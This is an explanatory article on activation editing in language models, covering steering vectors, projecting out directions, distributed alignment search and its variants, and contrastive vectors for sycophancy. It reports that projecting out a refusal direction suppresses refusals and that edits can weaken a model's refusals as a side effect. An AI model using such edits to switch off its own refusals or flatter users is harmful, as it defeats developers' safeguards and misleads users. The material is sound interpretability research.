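# Finding the directions in a language model's activations that drive a behaviour, and testing whether edits along them stay selective

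## What is a direction in a model's activations, and what does an edit along it do?

Activation editing changes a language model's behaviour by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Researchers have used such edits to make models refuse more or fewer requests, shift the sentiment of a text, and raise or lower sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its practical value depends on whether an edit is selective, meaning that it changes the intended behaviour and little else.

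### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for one layer as:

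x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the vector for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it. Editing depends on this persistence. If we change the vector at layer 10, every later layer works from the changed version. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the final layer, the model turns the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

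The algebra of editing is the same in two dimensions as in several thousand, so we can use an example that is easy to draw. Our example is the toy activation h = (2, 1).

### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. For example, v = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction because 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how far the activation lies along that direction. For the activation h = (2, 1) and the direction v, it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Several directions together span a subspace, whose rank is the number of independent directions needed to span it. A line has rank 1 and a plane has rank 2.

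A direction need not line up with any single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole residual stream were rotated, and every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the first number in h to mean anything, and researchers have to find the interesting directions another way.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model's activations contain meaningful directions. It goes back to word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its modern form, in which a network represents features, meaning properties of its input, as directions, and an activation is a sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.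 Part of the paper's argument for expecting this is that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, and a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which a single direction can't capture but a two-dimensional subspace can. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. A result on a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello shows why the choice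 of feature matters. A linear classifier trained to tell whether a stone was black or white scored 62–75%, while one trained to tell whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%.

### Three edits

The simplest edit is steering, which adds a multiple α of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1.5 the toy activation becomes (2.9, 2.2). Projecting out removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

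h′ = h − (v·h)v

Here, projecting out v subtracts 2v and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to a direction for refusal, adding it to induce refusals and projecting it out to suppress them.

An interchange intervention swaps in a component from a second run. The researcher runs the model on another input, the source, records its activation s at the same place, and gives h the amount of v that s has:

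h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v

If s = (0, 3), then v·s = 2.4. The edit adds 0.4v and gives (2.24, 1.32).

All three formulas take v as given. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on examples of a behaviour and subtract the average on examples without it, which is called a difference in means. Distributed alignment search instead learns which subspace to swap.

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whether or not the concept was already present, whereas projecting out does nothing to an activation that has no component along v. The vector's length affects how far steering moves an activation, but it has no effect on projecting out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point about a well-known experiment on refusal, which added a raw difference-in-means vector to the activations but rescaled the same vector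 to length 1 before projecting it out. In the toy case, adding (1.2, 1.6), which is 2v, moves h twice as far as adding v does. Projecting out the line through (1.2, 1.6) gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as for v.

The size of the addition also matters. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) scale each addition to the length of the activation they are editing, and in their main experiments they add 12% of that length per layer. The toy h has length 2.24, so adding 1.5v adds 67% of its length, far more than they add at each layer.

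Projecting out a direction is risky because it sets the component along that direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the resulting vector is not guaranteed to lie anywhere meaningful in activation space, and reports that one model produced nonsense after the edit. A swap is somewhat safer in this respect because the model produced the new component on some input, although the combination of that component with the rest of h may still be new.

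Every edit can be extended from one direction to a subspace. If the columns of a matrix B are k mutually perpendicular directions, projecting out the subspace they span gives h′ = h − BBᵀh. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with k = 2 and an extra factor for removing only part of the component. A larger k removes more of a behaviour that one direction only partly captures, but it also removes more of everything else. In the two-dimensional toy space, projecting out two such directions leaves (0, 0).

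### Reading a direction and intervening on it

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. A linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a linear probe trained on toy activations flags sycophancy whenever v·h exceeds 1, and it flags h. This shows that information about sycophancy is present in h, but not whether any later layer uses it. Lee and colleagues call the presence of this information "representation formation" and its use by later layers "representation use", and only an intervention can provide evidence about use.

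A probe can also learn features that are merely correlated with the concept it is meant to detect. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could predict better by also encoding maleness in its weights. Steering along those weights would then affect gender as well as language.

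The layer where probes best detect a property can be a poor place to edit it. Wang and colleagues studied a 28-layer model that handles text, sound and images, and found that probes trained on sound or images best recognised emotion in text at the last layer. Adding a joy direction there raised the probability of joy, as a separate classifier scored the model's output, by 0.02, and a random direction of equal size raised it by the same amount. Adding a joy direction at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and spreading the edit over four layers raised it by 0.55. Their headline 26-fold gap compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one, so it overstates the effect of the choice of layer. Comparing single-layer edits gives a factor of about seven, but that comes from 30 prompts, and the interval at layer 18 just includes zero. These caveats don't affect the null result at the last layer.

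Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors on medical questions that a model usually answered correctly on repeated attempts but got wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others 71.6% of the time, a real but weak signal given that always guessing the more common label would have scored 66.7%. None of 29 steering set-ups, tested on 1,273 questions, reliably corrected the errors. Yet erasing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did not lower it. The model therefore depended on that direction, apparently for answering medical questions in general. Consistent with this, on average 88% of the direction for a given kind of error coincided with a shared direction separating wrong answers from right ones.

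### Why an edit can reach other features

The problem appears in the toy example if later layers read a second feature along (1, 0) and a third along (−0.8, 0.6).

| Edit | Activation | Along v | Along (1, 0) | Along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Add 1.5v | (2.9, 2.2) | 3.5 | 2.9 | −1 |
| Project out v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Swap with (0, 3) | (2.24, 1.32) | 2.4 | 2.24 | −1 |

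Projecting out v unintentionally cuts the second feature from 2 to 0.8 and leaves the third at −1. If an edit moves an activation by some amount along v, the reading along another direction u changes by that amount times u·v. The second feature's direction, (1, 0), has a dot product of 0.6 with v, so removing 2 units of v removes 1.2 units of that feature. The third feature doesn't change because the dot product of its direction, (−0.8, 0.6), with v is 0.

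Language models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so they can't keep all the features perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Packing in more features than dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear weakly active. The network can tolerate this when features rarely occur together.

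In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note that language models represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They find strong superposition in four families of open models. They also cite a lower bound on the largest overlap between any two of n unit vectors in m dimensions, √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 50,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015, so lack of space alone forces only slight overlaps, far below the 0.6 in the toy example. Larger overlaps occur for other reasons. In Liu's medical experiment, the directions for three kinds of error had an average dot product of 0.82 in one model and 0.34 in another. Estimation can add to the problem, because, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, a direction computed from contrasting examples may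 include other factors that happened to co-occur in them.

An edit can be selective even when two features' directions overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a layer stores a feature from the vector that reads it out, and prove that the two can differ greatly. Each feature's storage vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readout vectors, rather than to their storage vectors. Suppose the model stores a fourth feature along (1, 0), which has a dot product of 0.6 with v, but reads it along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to v. Its reading is 1.25 both before and after each of the three edits. Comparing directions is therefore a poor substitute for running the edited model and seeing what changes.

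### What selectivity requires

Park and colleagues build selectivity into their definition of an intervention: adding the vector should change the target concept and no concept that can vary independently of it. Language and gender qualify as independent, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian do not, because one text cannot make both. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, states the requirement as two conditions on an added vector αv, for any positive α. The probability of the target attribute must rise, and the probability of every independent attribute z must stay exactly where it was:

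P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h)

No experiment can check that for every z, so researchers measure a finite list of other behaviours and abilities. In practice, selectivity is the degree to which an edit changes the target behaviour while leaving those others alone. Any change outside the target is a side effect. The proofs that link directions to clean interventions offer little reassurance because, as Lee and colleagues stress, they cover only the last layer. Steering tends to work best in the middle of the network, where many non-linear steps still separate the edit from the output and can amplify or absorb a small disturbance.

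In safety work, side effects can decide whether an edit is worth making. A developer who projects out a direction to stop a model flattering its users still wants the model to reason correctly and refuse to help with crimes. If the edit weakens those refusals, it has replaced a minor problem with a dangerous one, and a test that measured only flattery would not detect this. Sharma and colleagues found similar side effects in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Projecting out the subspace for refusing one category of request often changed the model's inclination to refuse other categories by about as much.

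## How does distributed alignment search find a direction?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction v in the swap formula, or a subspace of several directions, by making many swaps and adjusting v until the language model's outputs match those predicted by a causal model. The causal model is a small program with named variables that a researcher proposes as a description of what the language model computes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

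### Testing a causal model with swaps

A language model might add two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the units, carrying a one if necessary and then adding the tens. A causal model of this procedure has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the causal model on 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, its output changes from 42 to 32.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses an addition problem to explain the matching test on a language model. The model runs on 17 + 25, the base input, while part of its activation takes the value it had on 30 + 47, the source input. An answer of 32 is evidence that this part of the activation plays the role of the carry. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap missed the carry, and 77 would mean that it brought over the whole source sum.

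A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables always have the same effect as the matching swaps inside the network. The matching, which pairs each variable with a part of the activation, is called an alignment. Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output equals the causal model's) ÷ (all swaps)

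This test is stricter than checking ordinary answers, because several different procedures can add correctly on every input, but only those with a carry predict 32 after the swap.

### An example with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem that DAS solves with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs p and q are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it computes "p and q". Two hidden neurons hold the input rotated by 20°:

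h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". The network classifies all four inputs correctly. The natural causal model has one variable for p and one for q, and combines them at the end.

The first neuron alone does not stand for p, because swapping it can give a different output from the one the causal model predicts. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the causal model takes p = 1 from the source, keeps q = 1 from the base, and predicts "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

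Undoing the rotation before copying fixes this. Rotating both activations back by 20° gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source, so the coordinates are p and q again. Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, which means "true". The direction v = (0.94, 0.34) represents p, although neither neuron does on its own, and the three operations are equivalent to the swap formula h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v.

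With four possible bases and four possible sources there are 16 swaps, few enough to try several directions on all of them:

| Angle of v | Output on the swap above (should be positive) | Correct swaps out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the first neuron) | −0.26 | 15 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 15 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 16 |
| 30° | 0.14 | 14 |

The first neuron already has an IIA of 94%, but a network that always output "false" would score 75%, because the causal model predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 swaps. An IIA is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Even a perfect IIA doesn't determine the exact direction, because every angle between about 14° and 23° in this network gets all 16 swaps right.

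### The algorithm

A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so DAS searches by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to v that reduce a measure of error called a loss. DAS uses cross-entropy as the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted output. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with v. IIA can't serve as the loss because it can stay the same when v improves. For example, turning v from 0° to 10° brings the failing swap closer to the right answer, but IIA stays at 15 out of 16.

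The procedure for one variable at one place in the network is:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h and s.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them without changing any lengths or angles. R starts out random.
3. Choose k coordinates of the rotated activations to stand for the variable, and copy their values from the source to the base.
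4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation from there.
5. Run the causal model on the same base input, with the variable set to its value on the source input, and compute the cross-entropy between the two outputs.
6. Adjust R to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.
7. Measure IIA on pairs held out from the training.

The network's weights never change, and neither does the causal model. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) puts it, only the alignment is trained. If the columns of a matrix B are the k directions that R sends to the chosen coordinates, the whole edit is

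h′ = h + BBᵀ(s − h)

When k = 1, this is the same as the formula with v. In practice, learning the k directions in B is enough, and Mueller and colleagues do this.

Earlier methods tested groups of neurons one at a time. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, on their hardware. Distributed alignment search (DAS) took 502 seconds, and it could also find directions that don't correspond to any group of neurons.

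### What the researcher has to supply

Gradient descent finds only the orientation of the subspace. The researcher chooses the causal model, the input pairs, the layer, the token position and the rank, and each of these choices can determine the result.

A badly chosen pair of questions can't distinguish between hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues propose that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its label. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping a subspace that holds the position should produce A, the fourth label in the base question, while swapping one that holds the label should produce D. If both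 questions had used the labels A, B, C and D in order, both hypotheses would have predicted D.

To choose the layer and token position, Mueller and colleagues train DAS at every layer and at a few hand-picked tokens, and report the best layer's result alongside the average. *PLOT* (2026) compares the effects of all the variables with the effects of many candidate sites at once, then pairs variables with sites using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections.

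Choosing the rank involves a trade-off, because a larger subspace makes a high IIA easier to reach but less informative. In the multiple-choice experiments, replacing the entire activation at the best layer transferred the answer label 100% of the time, even though this edit has no selectivity at that token. On science questions, it transferred the answer's position 72–74% of the time, while DAS did better in the open models Llama 3.1 8B (84%) and Gemma 2 2B (88%).

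Muratore and Mathis object that requiring a causal model forces researchers to write down an algorithm for a behaviour before they have studied the network, even though IIA uses only the algorithm's outputs. In their method, the researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and gives a rule for which answer should follow a swap. The model's own probabilities serve as the training targets. With the same data and amount of training, the method performs about as well as DAS on the benchmark.

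The comparison also exposed a problem with training on correct answers. In 111 held-out pairs of science questions, the model had answered the source question wrongly. A faithful swap should carry that wrong answer over to the base question. It did so 86% of the time when the subspace was trained on the model's own probabilities, and 72% when it was trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers apparently makes the subspace reflect the task more and the model's own computation less.

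A low IIA is harder to interpret than a high one. For the carry in addition, the best layer reached only 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma, and Muratore and Mathis found that a random subspace of the same rank scores 26%. The models may not carry ones at all, or they may do it in a form that DAS can't capture. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to produce as many tokens as they had just seen. Some networks aligned very well with simple counting programs, others aligned approximately and a few didn't align at all, depending on the architecture, the size and seemingly minor details of the task.

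The rotation may cause some of these failures because it keeps the subspaces for different variables perpendicular, so it can't cleanly separate two variables that the network stores along overlapping directions. Grant and colleagues therefore extended DAS to general linear maps, which can also stretch and slant the space. This fixes some of the failures but also gives the search more ways to find a fit by chance.

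### The first experiments, and the problem of naming

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that had learned a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. Their causal model has one variable for whether w = x and another for whether y = z. In the network's first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while a limited search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. A rival causal model, with a variable for the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, which is chance.

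The perfect score came from using 8 of the layer's 16 dimensions for each variable, so the two variables together filled the whole layer. The results with fewer dimensions are more informative, at 97% with two dimensions per variable and 88% with one. These figures are for the training pairs and the best of three runs, but a 16-by-16 matrix has little capacity to memorise 640,000 pairs.

The second experiment used BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, which Geiger and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses such implications, so "not playing instruments" implies "not playing sitars". The causal model therefore has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for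 whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second. DAS again reached 100%, at layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable.

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether half of the dimensions in each subspace held the identity of a single word or object. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the subspace. This failed in the puzzle network, with an IIA of 51%, so the subspace for "w = x" seems to hold the relation itself. It succeeded in BERT, with an IIA of 98%, which showed that the subspace that had passed every test as a representation of "the first word implies the second" actually stored the identities of the two words.

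The original swaps couldn't have revealed this. If the source sentences contain "taxi" and "car", the output is the same whether the swap copies only the information that the first word implies the second, or copies both words and leaves later layers to work out the relation.

A high IIA for a variable shows that the subspace holds enough information to set that variable, but the subspace may hold other information too. Editing BERT's "implication" subspace, for example, would also change the model's record of which words the sentences contained, which could affect any other computation that relied on those words. To justify naming a subspace after one variable, researchers also need to propose other variables that might explain the same result and look for them in the same subspace, though this tests only the alternatives they have thought of.

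### Boundless DAS: learning the rank

In these experiments the researchers set the rank by hand and tried a few values. Trying every rank for a 1,024-dimensional activation would take 1,024 separate searches. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the rank during training.

Boundless DAS gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and swaps that fraction of it. The weight of coordinate i depends on two learned boundaries, a and c:

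mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((c − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the boundaries are. Early in training, β is large and the boundaries are blurred. With a = 0, c = 200 and β = 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of about 0.27, so gradient descent can still move the boundary if that would help. As β shrinks towards 0, the weights inside the boundaries approach 1 and those outside approach 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the edit an ordinary swap.

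They applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt instructed it to answer "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Variables in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
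| Is the amount above the lower price? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower price, and is it below the upper price? | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 70% | about 60% |
| The pair of prices, as one variable | 72% | about 60% |

The first two causal models beat their baselines by 36 to 40 points and the other two by only 10 to 12, so Alpaca very probably checks the amount against each price. (IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error.) Alpaca computed the results of these checks by about layer 10, shortly after reading the amount, and later layers copied them to the final token.

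The alignment also worked on prompts that differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues trained it on one pair of prices and tested it on another, and IIA went from 94% to 95%. IIA was 83% when they added irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 71%, which suggests that the model often made the same checks and made its error elsewhere.

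When Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a model of the same size with random weights, it found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer. The IIA of those alignments fell to 0% on every transfer test.

Each variable needed 5–10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. That is far more than a single direction, even though each variable has only two values.

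### HyperDAS: learning where to look

Boundless DAS still has to run separately at each token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the position with a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose outputs configure an edit to the target model. The user picks a layer and describes a concept in plain language, such as "the country of a city". The hypernetwork uses this description and the target model's activations on both inputs to choose which tokens to pair and which subspace to swap.

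In their example the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris". After the swap, the target model, Llama 3 8B, completes the base sentence with "France". To build the subspace, HyperDAS starts from one learned set of perpendicular directions and reflects them in a plane that depends on the description:

u′ = u − 2(w·u)w/(w·w)

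The hypernetwork computes w from the description, and u is any of the original directions. A reflection keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so the result is always a valid subspace. In the main experiments, the subspace had 128 dimensions.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a swap changes one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and leaves its other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7, against 76.0 for multi-task DAS, a version of DAS that trains for both goals but always edits the same token. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation.

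A method this flexible might add new information to the model instead of finding what is already there. To reduce this risk, Sun and colleagues blocked several shortcuts. For example, the hypernetwork could have used the attribute the base sentence asks about to detect when the answer should stay the same, and made no edit in those cases. That would score well without locating the concept, so they hid this part of the sentence from the hypernetwork.

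The best version of HyperDAS usually read from the last token of a city's name in the source and wrote to the one before it in the base. This is a reason for caution, because a concept with a definite location should be read from and written to the same token. A version designed to treat both inputs alike scored 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the drop from the best version's score came from verbs, one of the five categories, so it may reflect unstable training more than a flaw in the idea.

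### An application: which pronoun comes next?

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study an error that people almost never make. A short text introduces a technician who goes by "they", then mentions a customer who goes by "she", and then returns to the technician. Language models often choose the wrong pronoun at this point. Trinley and colleagues proposed three causal models:

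- **Binding:** the model recalls which pronoun the text gave the technician, and answers "they".
- **Recency:** it repeats the latest pronoun, and answers "she".
- **Stereotype:** it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, and answers "he".

They trained alignments for each hypothesis in six open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and held out 20% of the examples for evaluation. Every hypothesis had some support in every model. At the best layer, IIA ranged from 60% for stereotype in the smallest model to 100% for both binding and recency in Gemma 2 9B. However, this first search used a mix of example types, and in many examples two hypotheses predicted the same pronoun, so an alignment for one could score well even if the model was following the other.

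Trinley and colleagues therefore built three further datasets, each designed to isolate one hypothesis, and tested every learned rotation on all three. The recency rotation was distinct from the others, scoring 99% in Gemma on the dataset that isolated recency, and 12% and 0% on the other two. The rotations for binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two behave like one overlapping subspace. Their summary lists three separable subspaces, but the evidence supports only two. As with BERT's record of words, training a subspace for each hypothesis did not guarantee that each one held a distinct variable.

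The paper's main result is that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of model behaviour. This percentage comes from a separate statistical model fitted to swaps of whole activations, with no learned rotation, so it doesn't measure the subspaces that DAS found. It is the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities for the three pronouns. High scores are also easy to get on this measure. Binding alone scored at least 86% in nine of the ten models in this part of the study, yet removing it from the full combination usually made little difference and sometimes improved the fit.

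## How is a behaviour such as sycophancy turned into a direction?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction using the output that a causal model predicts after each swap. A short program can predict that output for the carry in an addition problem, but not for flattery. If a user shares a weak poem and the model's "sycophancy" variable changes from 0 to 1, thousands of replies would fit that change. Training a direction to produce any one of them would mostly fit it to that reply's wording.

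Researchers therefore use a contrast instead of the variable. They collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't, then look for a direction that accounts for the difference.

### Averaging over contrasting pairs

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that methods for building such a direction differ mainly in how many contrasting examples they use and where in the model they read the activations. Activation Addition runs the model on a single pair of prompts and subtracts one activation from the other. Contrastive activation addition averages these differences over many pairs, which reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording.

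Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. In one, the developers say they would like the model to use more slang, and ask whether it consents. Answer A accepts the change and answer B rejects it. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the letter at the end, and the direction is the average difference between their activations at that letter:

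v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, letter showing the behaviour) − a(question, other letter)]

This direction is a difference in means. It requires no training and is the single vector that best fits all the paired differences in the least-squares sense. Computing one took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

Adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B made the model endorse a user's plan to eat only dessert, and subtracting it made the model object on health grounds. The multiple-choice results for sycophancy were weaker. In the 13B model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 63% without an edit, 56% after subtracting the vector and 60% after adding it, so both edits lowered it. The hallucination vector worked as intended. Subtracting it lowered the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 54% to 42%, and adding it raised the probability to 78%.

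### What else the contrast picks up

A difference in means includes every property that differs on average between the two sets of examples. The answer letter is the easiest case to work through. Suppose the behaviour contributes b to each paired difference, and the letter contributes ℓ when the sycophantic answer is A and −ℓ when it is B. If a fraction p of the sycophantic answers are A, the average is

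v = b + (2p − 1)ℓ

With p = 0.5 the letter's effect cancels out, but with p = 0.8 the vector contains 0.6ℓ. The letter strongly affects activations. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, but they could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, kept the answer letter the same within each pair of prompts. Both prompts end in "Answer: (A)", but they order the options differently, so that A is the user's favoured answer in one and the model's own answer in the other.

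The choice of examples can also mix answer labels into a direction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers directions meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence implies another. If the model's errors fall mostly on one label, contrasting its successes with its failures also contrasts the labels. The resulting direction may push the model towards a label without improving its reasoning. A direction extracted by another method, principal component analysis, had the same problem, and steering with it reduced accuracy on sentence pairs labelled "entailment" to 44.2%.

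*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found a similar confound in steering against social bias, where the test questions include "unknown" as an option. A model can appear less biased just by choosing "unknown" more often. At the higher of two strengths, the contrastive direction raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7 percentage points, and accuracy on questions whose text determines the answer fell from 48.3% to 45.8%. A direction designed to avoid this confound, built from the gradients of the option probabilities, changed the "unknown" rate by half a percentage point and raised accuracy to 49.3%.

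Topic can have a larger effect. In an experiment on ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) drew about 90% of the examples from one of five topic groups. The direction computed from averages then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. (The cosine is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.) Projecting the topic direction out of the vector raised the score to 0.583, but this requires topic labels. A projection estimated from the concept labels alone raised it to 0.543.

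Pairs of written replies can differ in length and tone as well as in sycophancy, a problem that pairs differing only in a letter mostly avoid. For example, the reply that endorsed the all-dessert diet was also more enthusiastic than the one that objected. Averaging over many such replies would produce a direction that represents enthusiasm as well as agreement, and also length if the flattering replies were longer.

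One safeguard is to test each direction before using it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, each pair containing one version written to express the behaviour and one to suppress it. A set of prompts passes only if steering changes the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour measured. This test can catch a direction contaminated by another behaviour, but only if that behaviour is measured.

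### Other ways to choose the direction

A linear probe is trained on the same kind of examples, but to classify them. With y = 1 for examples that show the behaviour and y = 0 for the rest, training minimises

−Σ [y log σ(w·h) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h))]

where σ is the sigmoid function. This loss depends only on how well w separates the two sets. A probe can therefore give a large weight to a small but reliable difference, even if that difference has no effect on the output.

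Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which the paired differences d vary most. If d̄ is their average, it chooses the unit vector v that maximises

Σ [v·(d − d̄)]²

Subtracting the average before PCA can remove the behaviour being studied. In the example with answer letters, balanced pairs have differences of b + ℓ and b − ℓ, which average to b. Subtracting b leaves the letter as the first principal component. Versions of PCA that don't subtract the average keep b. With either method, v and −v fit equally well, so the researcher has to check which one increases the behaviour.

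Chen and colleagues do subtract the average, which makes their same-letter pairs essential. They keep 100 or 150 components and split each activation, after subtracting the average difference μ, into a part z inside this subspace and a remainder r. They then rescale both:

h′ = μ + β²z + βr

Raising β increased honest answers, and lowering it increased sycophantic ones. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between β and the behaviour averaged 0.92, compared with −0.12 for contrastive activation addition, which often had the opposite effect at higher strengths. The method offers smoother control, but it rescales the entire activation, including the part outside the subspace, rather than editing along a sycophancy direction. The subspace also describes how the pairs differ from their average, not the average effect of sycophancy.

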